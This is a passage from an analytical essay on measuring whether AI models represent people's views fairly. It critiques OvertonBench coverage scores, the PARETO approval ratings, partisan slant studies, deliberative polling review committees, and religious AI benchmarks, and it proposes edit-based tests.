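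The researchers later reported scores for three newer models, but no participant read those models' answers. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted how participants would have rated them. On the political questions, the predicted scores were 0.348 for Grok-4 and 0.327 for GPT-5.1, behind only o4-mini, and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro, below all the others. The newest models that participants rated themselves were released in April 2025.

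All these scores also depend on who the participants were. They were people in the United States, so a view that is common in India or Poland but rare among Americans might not form a cluster. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to October 2026 and found four studies of coverage that met their criteria. None of the four compared countries or subgroups.

### A majority or a mean

The paper defines a view as covered if a majority of its holders feel that the answer represents them, but its calculation counts a view as covered only if their average rating is at least 4. Suppose six people hold a view and rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. Four of the six feel fully represented, so the view is covered under the definition. But the average of all six ratings is about 3.67, so the calculation counts the view as not covered.

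The mean rule is almost always the stricter one. Let $p$ be the share of holders who give a 4 or 5, and suppose that these are the people who feel represented. None of them can give more than 5, and none of the rest can give more than 3, so

$$\text{mean rating} \le 5p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 2p$$

The mean can reach 4 only if $p$ is at least one half, so any view that passes the mean rule also passes the majority rule, except in an exact tie, such as three ratings of 5 and three of 3. Many views could pass the majority rule but fail the mean rule, so the published scores probably understate coverage as the paper defines it. Anyone could calculate by how much from the public data.

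The mean rule has the advantage of reflecting very low ratings, which a majority rule would hide. Two ratings of 1 among six suggest that the answer badly misses some members of the cluster, or that the algorithm has grouped two different views together. But readers could easily misread a score of 0.39 as meaning that 39 percent of people felt represented. If every cluster on every question had rated an answer 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, two thirds of participants would have felt fully represented, and the model's score would be zero.

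Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested the effect of the cut-off by lowering it in steps from 4.0 to 3.6. They describe the rankings as highly robust, and the top three models on the full set stayed the same. The order below them was less stable. The typical agreement between the original unweighted ranking and the new ones was 0.64 on Kendall's measure, so about five of the 28 pairs of models changed places. The test also covers only the order of the models, not their scores. A lower cut-off can only raise those scores, and at 3.6 the six people above would count as represented.

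### What "represented in this response" can mean

The wording of the question allows two readings. Suppose a participant thinks companies should be free to emit carbon, and a model gives one paragraph to her case and another, equally long, to the case for regulation. She could reasonably give the response a 5 because it represents her perspective, or a 3 because half of it argues against her.

If most people read it the second way, an answer may score low because it is balanced. If three clusters each gave the two-paragraph answer a 3, its coverage would be zero. An answer that argued only for regulation might get a 5 from one cluster and a 1 from each of the others, for a coverage of 0.33. The one-sided answer would then score higher, even though it left out the views of two of the three groups.

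A real question about carbon emissions shows something similar. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate it with three clusters: 49 people who wanted strict rules, eight who wanted companies left alone and three who wanted to balance regulation against its economic cost. The o4-mini model argued for strict rules and satisfied only the 49. Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach and satisfied only the three. Both answers get 0.33, and their weighted scores are 0.82 and 0.05. (The paper's own table has four clusters for its climate question, apparently because one more participant formed a cluster alone. That single person lowers both unweighted scores to 0.25.)

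Llama's answer was balanced in that it took a middle position, but it didn't set out the three views. Its low coverage seems deserved, because a compromise can leave both sides unrepresented. The researchers also describe an ideal answer that reports what some people argue, what others argue and what a third group supports, and they give it a perfect score. But that answer is hypothetical, and nobody rated it. Whether the 49 supporters of strict rules would give it a 4 depends on how they read the question.

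*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* asked raters whether an answer included their view, and found that their replies correlated strongly with their replies about fairness and general approval. People asked whether their view is present may therefore partly be reporting whether they like the answer. Somewhat reassuringly, answers with a short paragraph for each side lost less than 10 percent in approval, on average, compared with answers that took the rater's side. Those answers had only two sides to present, however, and an answer with a paragraph for each of nine views would be tedious to read.

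*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* also objects that the OvertonScore always improves when an answer includes more perspectives, even though adding one group's view may put off another group. This is true of the score as a concept, which treats an answer as a set of views, but not of the score as calculated. Participants rate the whole answer, so a new paragraph for one cluster can pull another cluster's average below 4 and reduce coverage.

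Later researchers have understood the measure in different ways. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) gives a third reading, describing it as the extent to which people agree with a model's statement. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapts the score to models' explanations of medical decisions and checks whether values that favour each option appear in the text. Models averaged 0.86 on this version, but 0.61 when it took into account how much text went to each side, since an answer can include a view and still give it much less space than its rival.

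Scoring the text directly removes the ambiguity, because the researchers decide what counts as including a view. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) does this by breaking people's comments into separate claims and checking how many a model's answer covers. It found that coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, which OvertonBench can't detect because everyone rates the same answers to the same plain questions. But scoring the text doesn't let people who hold a view judge whether the model has stated their claim fairly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues first tried matching texts automatically, but gave it up after it failed on long answers and on sentences that made several claims.

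A simpler remedy would be to ask people two questions: does the answer mention your view, and does it state that view fairly? A participant who finds her view in one of two paragraphs could then say yes to both questions, whatever she thought of the other paragraph.

### Coverage and perceived slant

An answer can seem neutral to readers but represent the views of few of them. The political questions came from a study in which people judged which party an answer favoured, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare coverage with perceived slant for the seven models in both studies. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of -0.41 between coverage and neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites this as proof that covering many views differs from giving safe, centrist answers. Llama's answer on carbon illustrates that difference well, but seven models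 are too few to prove a general relationship. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about -0.9 to 0.5, so the true correlation could well be zero or positive.

The researchers suggest that an answer presenting several views may look biased when readers compare it with a bland one. The results for o4-mini, which ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier study and had the highest coverage on the political questions, only partly fit this explanation. They fit on defunding the police, where o4-mini covered 12 of 17 views, and on the death penalty, where it covered six of nine, according to the question-by-question scores in the paper's appendix. On climate policy, though, it covered only the cluster that wanted strict rules, which made up about 80 percent of participants, so readers who saw a slant in that answer would have been right.

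Siding with the majority helps a model most in the weighted score, where o4-mini led on the political questions with 0.540 and the next model scored 0.398. It can also help in the unweighted score. On climate policy, three of the eight models covered no clusters, so a model could beat them by satisfying just one. The link between coverage and slant may therefore come partly from one-sided answers that satisfied a cluster and partly from broad answers that readers mistook for biased ones. Comparing slant and coverage for each answer, instead of averaging each model's results first, would help separate the two.

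## Asking opposing sides to rate the same answers

Coverage scores allow for many views on one question, sometimes more than a dozen. A coarser test divides people into the two main sides of an issue and has both rate the same text. Jonathan Stray and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, ran such a test on a large scale in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* and released the ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

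One part of the study came close to a test of endorsement. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 argue one side of an issue, then asked people on both sides how strongly they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response." The five possible replies were scored from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree") in steps of 0.25, and a side's approval score is its average. Across 20 American political issues, people on the conservative side gave text arguing their own position an average of 0.74 and text arguing against it 0.47. People on the liberal side gave 0.75 and 0.48.

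A score of 0.75 corresponds to "agree", so GPT-5.4 was fairly good at writing answers that each side approved of. As with coverage scores, though, the average doesn't show how many people approved. If everyone who approved chose "strongly agree" and everyone else was neutral, an approval rate of 48 percent would produce an average of 0.74. If those who approved chose "agree" and everyone else strongly disagreed, the same average would require an approval rate of almost 99 percent. The public data would show the actual share.

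The study also didn't measure how people rate a statement written by someone who shares their view, so 0.74 might be as high as such a statement could score, or well below that. Conservatives gave their highest approval to the conservative text on 17 of the 20 issues, but liberals preferred the liberal text on only 14. On five of the other six, liberals preferred an answer that a model gave without being told to take their side.

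### Twenty issues and eight answers

The issues included abortion, gun control, deportation and school vouchers, and all of them were more about values than facts. For each one, the researchers adapted a question from established surveys, and a participant's answer determined whether the study's scores counted them as a conservative or a liberal on that issue alone. For example, a self-described conservative who wanted a $15 minimum wage counted as a liberal when rating answers about the minimum wage. Each participant gave a position on four issues, and most took the conservative side on some and the liberal side on others.

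Grouping people this way is better than grouping them by party, but the sides are still broad. On abortion, one side wanted it legal in all or most cases and the other wanted it illegal in all or most cases, so the second side included both opponents who would allow several exceptions and opponents who would allow none.

The 200 prompts came from Reddit and were lightly edited. Each issue had ten, ranging from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. One writer asked why affirmative action isn't racist, and another asked whether immigration officers could arrest a Spanish-speaking neighbour who had slammed his door in the writer's face. Answers to charged prompts like these received lower approval than answers to neutral ones. This makes the result for one-sided text harder to interpret, because GPT-5.4 was answering a stranger's question rather than setting out a position. A supporter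 of public healthcare might dislike a reply because half of it addresses a hostile premise, even if everything in it about her view is right.

Each prompt got eight answers of about 150 words, making 1,600 answers in total. Five were default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for the policy, one against it and one balanced answer. The instructions for the one-sided answers were to state arguments as facts, without attributing them to "supporters", and to leave out disclaimers. For the balanced answer, GPT-5.4 shortened the two one-sided texts to equal length and put them between a brief opening and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs. The conservative case came first in half of the balanced answers.

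Each of the 7,434 participants read four answers, each on a different issue. Participants were told that an AI had written the answers, but not which model or what instructions it had received. General distrust of AI could therefore have lowered the scores, and 12 to 16 percent of people who strongly disliked an answer expressed such distrust in their comments. Each answer got only about 19 ratings on average, counting both sides, so the findings rely on averages over many answers.

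### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues tested one-sided statements as a by-product of trying to define political neutrality. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) had earlier proposed that a model should answer a controversial question in the way that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. He called this *maximum equal approval* and described it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, under which editors try to describe a dispute so that all the major participants agree that the text presents their views accurately.

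The formal definition has two steps. The first discards every answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other one scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The answers that survive form the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}$. The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

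Suppose a model could give any of five answers about abortion, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Opponents of abortion | Supporters of legal abortion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues against abortion | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Argues for legal abortion | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Leans towards legal abortion | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Presents both cases | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Declines to answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

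Declining to answer has the smallest gap between the two sides' ratings, but both sides prefer the answer that presents both cases, so the refusal is not on the frontier. The other four answers are on the frontier because replacing any of them with one that one side rates higher would lower the other side's rating. Of these four, the answer that presents both cases has the smallest gap, so it is the answer of maximum equal approval.

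The formula can give odd results when researchers have tested only a few answers. A sixth answer might score 0.61 with opponents and 0.80 with supporters. That is 0.01 lower with opponents and 0.15 higher with supporters than the answer presenting both cases, yet it loses under the formula because its gap is 0.19. The paper's theory avoids this by assuming that answers vary so finely that one on the frontier will always score the same with both sides. With only eight kinds of answer, the researchers also tried measuring imbalance by the ratio of the two scores, and then by the lower of the two scores. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues whichever formula they used, and no other kind won more than three.

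On average, the balanced answer scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals, 0.06 less than each side gave text arguing its own case. Stray and colleagues call this drop small because it is less than 10 percent of the score. But people still gave about 0.47 to text that argued against them, so most of the scale went unused. The drop is about 22 percent of the gap between the scores for opposing text and own-side text.

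Approval also fell much more on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when the text went from arguing their side to presenting both, and on moving money from police departments to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14 percent. The researchers attribute these drops to people who object to any mention of the other side. They rule out bias because each side always got a paragraph of the same length, but I doubt that equal length is enough to rule it out.

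Cases of equal length can still differ in quality. The opening, both cases and the closing had to fit within 150 words, so each case shrank to perhaps a third of its original length. If the cuts removed an opponent's religious reasons or the exceptions she would allow, she had reason to approve less, whatever she thought of the other paragraph.

Stray suggested in 2025 that even the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win the approval of only 20 percent of each side. PARETO had no question about Gaza, but every issue it covered had at least one kind of answer with an average score above 0.60 from both sides. The two figures measure different things. An average of 0.60 is possible even if only 20 percent of people approve and everyone else is neutral.

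### The models' default answers

Four of the five models' default answers were more popular with liberals than with conservatives:

| Default answer from | Conservatives | Liberals | Issues on which it was on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 of 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 of 20 |
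| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 of 20 |

Grok 4.1's answers leaned in different directions on different issues, although it looks the most even-handed on average. Liberals liked its answers better on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, while conservatives liked them better on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other kind of answer did better with one side without doing worse with the other.

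GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.72 with liberals, and the text in which it openly argued the liberal case scored only slightly higher, at 0.75. With conservatives, that text scored 0.13 lower than the default answers. Either the default answers already stated the liberal view almost as well as an argument written for that purpose, or approval depends largely on qualities other than how well an answer states the rater's view.

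### What an approval rating measures

Stray originally proposed asking people whether an answer fairly represents their view "among others", rather than whether it is the text they want. He used "approval" only as shorthand for a yes to the first question. The main PARETO results come from the statement "I approve of this AI response", which is closer to the second question.

The researchers checked whether the wording mattered. Participants also rated whether the response was fair, whether it included their view, whether it was biased against their view, whether the AI had summarized the issue well, whether they trusted the AI, and whether they would use it again. The ratings all correlated positively, mostly strongly. The statement about bias had the weakest correlations, probably because it was the only one where agreeing meant criticizing the response, and such reversals confuse some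 people. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure one underlying attitude, as earlier researchers had found when people rated the accuracy, fairness and completeness of news.

If that is right, it weakens tests of endorsement. Raters who can report only how much they like a text overall can't say whether it is fair to their view, however carefully researchers word the question.

Strong correlations don't prove this, though. Participants rated the statements about each response together, on the same five-point scale, which encourages similar replies. Including arguments against a rater's position also strengthens the correlations, because she will usually find such a text unfair, think it leaves out her view and not approve of it. Suppose a side's approval averages 0.75 for its own case, 0.69 for a balanced answer and 0.48 for the opposing case, and its fairness ratings average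 0.75, 0.74 and 0.50. The correlation between the two sets of averages is 0.98, even though approval drops six times as much as fairness from the side's own case to the balanced answer.

The actual ratings showed a similar difference. Approval was about 8 percent lower for balanced text than for own-side text, but agreement that the response was fair was at most 2 percent lower. If both statements had measured only how much people liked the response, the two drops should have been similar. Raters evidently could like an answer somewhat less without calling it less fair.

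It is harder to tell whether they were judging fairness to their own view. The statement "This AI response is fair" doesn't specify to whom. Someone who took it to mean fair to both sides should have rated the balanced answer well above a text that argued only her case, yet on average people rated the balanced answer slightly lower. Perhaps they noticed that it was more even-handed but liked it less, and the two reactions cancelled out. Or perhaps they judged only how the text treated their own view, which both versions presented. The averages fit either explanation, and none of the seven statements was directly about whether the response stated the rater's view fairly.

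The participants' written comments suggest that approval depends on much besides fairness. A language model sorted the comments by the reasons people gave. Among people who liked a one-sided answer, 87 percent praised its clarity or brevity and 78 percent its respectful tone. Only 32 percent said it reflected the user's perspective accurately, and 36 percent liked that it agreed with the user. People who didn't mention accuracy may still care about it, and 87 percent seems high for unprompted praise of clarity, so the model may have overcounted it. Even so, a clear and polite text could probably get much of its approval without stating anyone's view especially well.

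Among people who strongly disliked a one-sided text, only 5 percent said that it misrepresented opposing views or attacked weak versions of them. Another 6 percent objected that it applied cost-benefit reasoning to a moral question. An opponent of abortion might make this second complaint about a text that supported her position throughout but gave none of her reasons.

A small experiment could show whether raters can separate fairness from liking. Researchers could show one group of abortion opponents the paragraph that states their case and ask whether it does so fairly. A second group of opponents would see the same paragraph followed by the case for legal abortion, and answer the same question about the first paragraph only. Similar ratings from the two groups would suggest that raters can ignore the opposing paragraph. Lower ratings from the second group would suggest that dislike of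 the opposing paragraph affects how raters judge their own side's paragraph.

### Slant is a different question

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans about political bias instead of approval. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Then 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments, comparing answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*). Raters said which of the two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

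On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Democrats saw this too, though less strongly than Republicans. OpenAI's o3 seemed to lean left on 27 topics and showed no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no slant on 21 topics, leaned left on six and leaned right on three. In a later round, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, raters judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models in late summer 2025.

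The prompts were also milder than PARETO's. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, cites a question about whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay at its current level. One of the Reddit prompts in PARETO asked how a $15 minimum wage would "benefit anyone". A model that answers the first question without apparent slant may still struggle with the second, because it must decide how to treat the user's assumption.

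The two studies seem to disagree about what people want. In Hall's account, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without slant. In PARETO, each side gave its highest approval to text that argued its own case, possibly because GPT-5.4 wrote the one-sided texts specifically to make a side's case, while the slanted answers in the first study were mostly models' unprompted opinions. Raters in the first study also judged both slant and quality, which may matter because people may be less inclined to call an answer slanted if they like it. That would make answers without slant look better than they are.

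Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that "like" buttons are a crude measure because a like doesn't show whether the user was reacting to slant. The same objection applies to using approval to measure fairness to a view, but slant ratings don't measure that fairness either. A refusal favours neither party but states no view. An answer that says opponents of abortion want to control women and its supporters don't care about human life might also seem neutral overall, because it insults both sides. And since raters judged slant in relation to the two parties, they had no particular reason to notice if an answer described secular opponents of abortion accurately but misrepresented religious ones.

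A slanted answer can still be a good statement of a view. Harrison describes an answer from an Alibaba model that called for abolishing the death penalty because everyone's life has value and execution rules out a second chance. Raters saw it as left-leaning. An opponent of the death penalty who believes in redemption might think it states her view exactly, while one who mainly fears executing an innocent person might think it leaves out his main reason. Both could reasonably call the answer left-leaning, so their slant ratings would not show this difference.

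## Approval by chosen representatives of each side

PARETO asked thousands of people for a quick verdict on a finished text. An opponent of abortion who thought one sentence of a statement was wrong could lower her rating, but she couldn't correct the sentence. An older procedure gives a few representatives of each side time to read a text closely and the power to have it changed. It is part of deliberative polling, a method of consulting the public that the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988.

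### How a deliberative poll works

Ordinary polls record people's opinions on issues they may never have considered. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin says his aim with Deliberative Polling is to find out what the public would think under good conditions, with sound evidence and time for discussion. Organisers have used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

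*Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) describes how eight electricity companies in and around Texas used deliberative polling between 1996 and 1998 to ask customers how to meet future demand for power. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 800 to 1,500 people, asked for their opinions, and invited them to a weekend of discussion. About 200 people came to each event. A committee of opposing interest groups had approved the briefing document they received beforehand, which gave the main arguments for and against each option. At the event they talked in groups of 12 to 20, each with a trained moderator, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed. At the end they answered the original survey again. Across the eight polls, the share willing to pay something extra for purposes such as more wind or solar power rose from 52 to 84 percent.

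A slanted briefing document could produce a change like that by itself, so the committee's review is important. In Texas, committee members represented consumers, environmentalists, shareholders, the oil industry and large industrial users. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) says their central job was to ensure the survey questions and written materials were complete, fair and balanced. The committees also reviewed the agendas, and many members later sat on the expert panels.

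### Settling the wording

In his criteria, Fishkin calls for the strongest evidence-based arguments on both sides of each proposal and a balanced advisory board to vet them. He doesn't specify whether the board must be unanimous or what the organisers should do if a member objects.

Luskin and colleagues report that in Texas, every committee produced a document that all its members could agree was fair and balanced. When everyone has to agree, a member who objects can hold up the text until the others change it or persuade him. An environmentalist might refuse to sign a paragraph that calls wind power unreliable, while a factory owner might refuse to sign one that doesn't mention reliability. Both could probably accept a sentence on how often wind farms stand idle and what backup power costs. Neither has to change his mind about wind farms, because signing only means he agrees that the document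 treats his side fairly.

South Korea avoided most of this bargaining in 2017, when 471 citizens considered whether the country should finish building two nuclear reactors. According to Participedia, the organising committee wrote the sourcebook's two chapters on the procedure and the background, and major stakeholders on each side wrote a chapter stating their case. Half of the copies, chosen at random, had the two sides' chapters in reverse order. Nuclear experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the other arguments, so each side could state its case as it wished and could also caricature its opponents. Chapters like these would make good comparison texts for a model's statements because they show what a side writes when it has full control.

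Objectors can also refuse to take part, as anti-nuclear groups did in 2020 during a Korean deliberation about spent nuclear fuel. The government replied that the committee was made up of neutral experts, and that it was self-contradictory for the groups to stress public deliberation while refusing to join in, according to Asia Economy's *Expansion Deliberation Process, 150 Citizen Participants OT on 27th*. Kim reports in *Ministry of Industry* that the committee's chair resigned and called the process half-hearted. Neutral experts can't approve a text on behalf of a side that has stayed away, though they can catch errors of fact.

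### Whether participants find the materials balanced

Organisers often cite participants' own evaluations. In a Q&A about a deliberative poll on climate change, the Stanford Woods Institute says that participants uniformly rate the briefing materials and experts very highly, but it gives no figures there. The European Policy Institute reports that, in a poll in North Macedonia, between 69 and 75 percent of participants gave at least 8 out of 10 to each of the briefing materials, the small groups, the plenary sessions and the whole event. However, participants were rating how valuable each had been in helping them clarify their positions, and a slanted document can also help people do that.

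Polls about AI provide even less evidence. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should build and use AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists some of those who vetted the materials, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions. It includes no participant ratings of balance, and the people it lists are closer to independent reviewers than to delegates from opposing sides.

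Even excellent ratings from participants would be weak evidence that a briefing had left nothing important out. Most of the Texans knew hardly anything about electricity policy before their weekend, so few would have noticed if the briefing had omitted the best argument against wind power, whereas a committee member from the oil industry would have noticed at once. That member's signature is better evidence that the text includes what his side considers important than a high average rating from 200 newcomers.

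### Who picks the delegates

The obvious objection is that organisers choose the committee and so decide who speaks for each side. In the Korean reactor poll, academic institutions nominated 17 candidates for the organising committee. Organisations for and against the reactors could object to candidates before the government appointed nine of them. Objecting can keep out people a side distrusts, but it doesn't let that side choose its own representatives.

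Inviting opposing organisations helps only if they attend. Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly, had an advisory panel to check that it was balanced, accurate and comprehensive. *Minutes advisory panel meeting one* lists people from Greenpeace, the main employers' federation and the trade unions as present. The member from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, sent his apologies. One missed meeting proves little, but when only one person represents a view, his absence can leave nobody to object on its behalf.

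Luskin and colleagues offer a partial reply, although they were addressing a broader worry that a poll's results might depend on accidents such as a persuasive expert. The eight Texas polls used 231 experts, 141 of whom appeared only once, and Lehr and colleagues note that each poll had its own advisory committee. Yet in every poll, average answers changed significantly on between 32 and 52 percent of the survey questions. If the choice of people had mattered a great deal, the results should have varied more.

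This is decent evidence that individual personalities didn't decide the outcome. It is weaker evidence that the choice of groups didn't, because all eight polls drew on much the same kinds of stakeholders. If organisers had left out the same group every time, the results would still have matched. The figures also show how many average answers moved, but not whether they moved the same way.

A test of a model could use the same idea more directly. Two organisers who don't trust each other could each pick a panel of opponents of abortion and show both panels the same statement by the model. If the panels ask for the same corrections, the choice of panel members probably matters little. If one panel wants a religious argument included and the other wants it left out, the organisers have learned that "opponents of abortion" was too broad a group for one statement.

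### Edits as a measure

All eight Texas committees eventually approved their documents. A test that recorded only whether delegates signed might therefore pass nearly every model, including one whose first draft was very poor. It would be more informative to record the number and kind of edits delegates need before they sign.

If a model writes that Catholics believe the bread and wine at Mass symbolise the body and blood of Christ, a Catholic delegate would change "symbolise" to "become". That one-word edit corrects an error about a central doctrine. Another delegate might rewrite a twenty-word sentence because it sounds irreverent. Counting changed words would make the second problem look twenty times worse than the first. Delegates should therefore label each edit by kind and mark which edits they require before signing and which they would merely prefer.

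People who are asked to edit a text will nearly always find something to change, so the count also needs a member baseline. Delegates could edit a statement by the model and another by a fellow Catholic, without knowing which was which. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Edits required before signing | Model's statement | Fellow Catholic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine wrong | 2 | 0 |
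| Belief or reason missing | 3 | 2 |
| Emphasis wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Tone | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

The model did as well as a member by the total number of edits, but it got doctrine wrong twice and the member never did. Most Catholics would surely consider that worse than a clumsy tone. A pass rule might allow no doctrinal corrections and compare only the other edits with the baseline.

The organisers would also have to decide who makes the revisions. If the model revises its own draft, later rounds partly measure how well it follows instructions, so the organisers should count the edits to the first draft separately. If a delegate won't sign any version, they should report a refusal rather than a very large number of edits, since no number of edits was enough.

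Some edits will contradict each other. If the model had written about Christians instead of Catholics, a Catholic delegate would want "become" and many Baptists would insist on "symbolise". The solution is to say which Christians believe what. The same problem arises with Islam. *Sacred or Synthetic?*, by Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, sorts Islamic rulings by the four major Sunni schools of thought, and a delegate from one school could hardly approve a statement on behalf of the other three, let alone Shiites.

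Edits show a developer what to fix, such as changing "symbolise" to "become", whereas an approval score of 0.6 doesn't identify the problem. But approval from a few representatives doesn't measure what share of the group would endorse the statement. Five bishops might approve a statement that most churchgoers wouldn't recognise as their view, and only a survey of churchgoers could reveal this.

### What the religious benchmarks ask

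In May 2026, researchers from four religious universities (Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva) launched a consortium called CEFE-AI and released the first parts of its AllFaith Benchmark for AI models. In Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), the ethicist Paul Martens says the purpose is to test whether models "fairly and accurately reflect our lived traditions". However, the first tests didn't ask believers to judge how models describe their faith.

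The best-known test checks whether models mention religion at all. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday questions, such as "How can I find my meaning in life?" Most of the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations. A language model filtered them and the researchers made the final selection. The researchers and their partner institutions wrote others, including Jewish contributions on workplace dress codes and the choice of a spouse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers and gave full marks to any that referred to a religion, religious practice or religious leader.

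In a presentation by CEFE-AI (2026), one answer about happiness gets the top score because it refers to Buddhism. The answer says the happiness that remains "when craving and aversion quiet down" is central to Buddhism, Stoicism and many contemplative traditions. The score would be the same whether a Buddhist considered this summary fair or shallow.

The researchers also surveyed 1,125 American adults, but asked only whether they would expect an answer to a given question to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Respondents saw no AI answers, and the instructions told them to imagine the questions coming up between two ordinary people.

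Across the survey's 343 questions, the typical rating was around 3, or "maybe". Wingate and colleagues then kept the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' behaviour, which makes the gap look larger than it would across the whole set. This affects the figures in Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, such as the 59 percent of people who expected religion in answers about grief and the 16 percent of AI answers that mentioned it.

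A second test checks for favouritism. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another. They covered every ordered pair of 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism, which produced 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 rated how encouraging each answer was from 1 to 7. Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of six people who checked them on a sample of 28 answers.

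Those six people judged how encouraging the answers were, so their agreement isn't evidence of whether the answers described the religions well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, called a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". The human raters judged such remarks strongly encouraging, while GPT-5.4 tended to rate them as discouraging. Hindus and Bahá'ís could have judged whether this is a fair account of how their faiths relate, but the study didn't include that step.

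Y Magazine's *Schooling AI on Faith* describes the third test, a multiple-choice exam on many religions. Believers can help write such an exam, and CEFE-AI has invited faith communities to contribute questions about their history and doctrine. But a model that picks the right option hasn't stated anything in its own words. Wingate seems well aware of this limitation. He argues in Wadsworth's *AI and Benchmarks* that experts from traditions such as Buddhism and Hinduism should speak for themselves, and his paper lists the accuracy and respectfulness of religious content as future work.

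Christian scholars helped grade answers about their own faith for the *AI Christian Benchmark* from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation. The benchmark put seven common questions about Christianity, including "Did Jesus rise from the dead?", to seven AI platforms and assessed their "theological reliability". A model could accurately explain what Christians believe about the resurrection and still disappoint a grader who wanted it to answer yes. Grades like these mix how fairly a model describes a belief with whether it agrees that the belief is true.

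The plan that most resembles approval by chosen representatives is the Interfaith Benchmark, from the Institute for Islamic, Christian, and Jewish Studies in Baltimore. ICJS (2026) announced in July that the benchmark will ask several models the same questions about the three religions and score the answers for accuracy, tone, bias and support for constructive dialogue. It was still in development in August, when the institute's director, Heather Miller Rubens, said she wanted 25 to 50 clergy, academics and educated lay leaders to evaluate the answers. They would judge whether each answer was factually accurate, using a shared rubric that might later help to train a judge model. The institute was also considering asking evaluators what an answer had left out and how they would improve it.

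Those last two questions are close to requests for edits. To measure approval with them, the institute would need to show evaluators the corrected answer and ask whether they now accept it. It would also need to record each evaluator's religion alongside the religion the answer describes, since a rabbi may well spot a mistake in a statement of Islamic belief but can't approve it on behalf of Muslims.

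## Summaries rated by the people they summarise

People can check a summary of what they have said against what they meant, whereas a rabbi who corrects a model's account of Judaism is checking a description of a tradition. Qualitative researchers have asked interviewees to check accounts of their own words since the 1980s, and call this *member checking*. The researcher gives interviewees the transcript, or her interpretation of it, and asks whether it represents them accurately.

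*Member checking* (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016) describes a careful example. The researchers interviewed 63 people recently diagnosed with melanoma about how they had noticed it and decided to seek help. Near the end of the analysis, they wrote a four-page summary, with quotations and blank spaces for comments, and posted it to 50 of them. Two of the others had died, seven were too ill and four might have moved. The covering letter explained that the results weren't final, so that people would feel free to disagree. Twenty-eight replied, and only a couple said that anything in the summary didn't match their experience.

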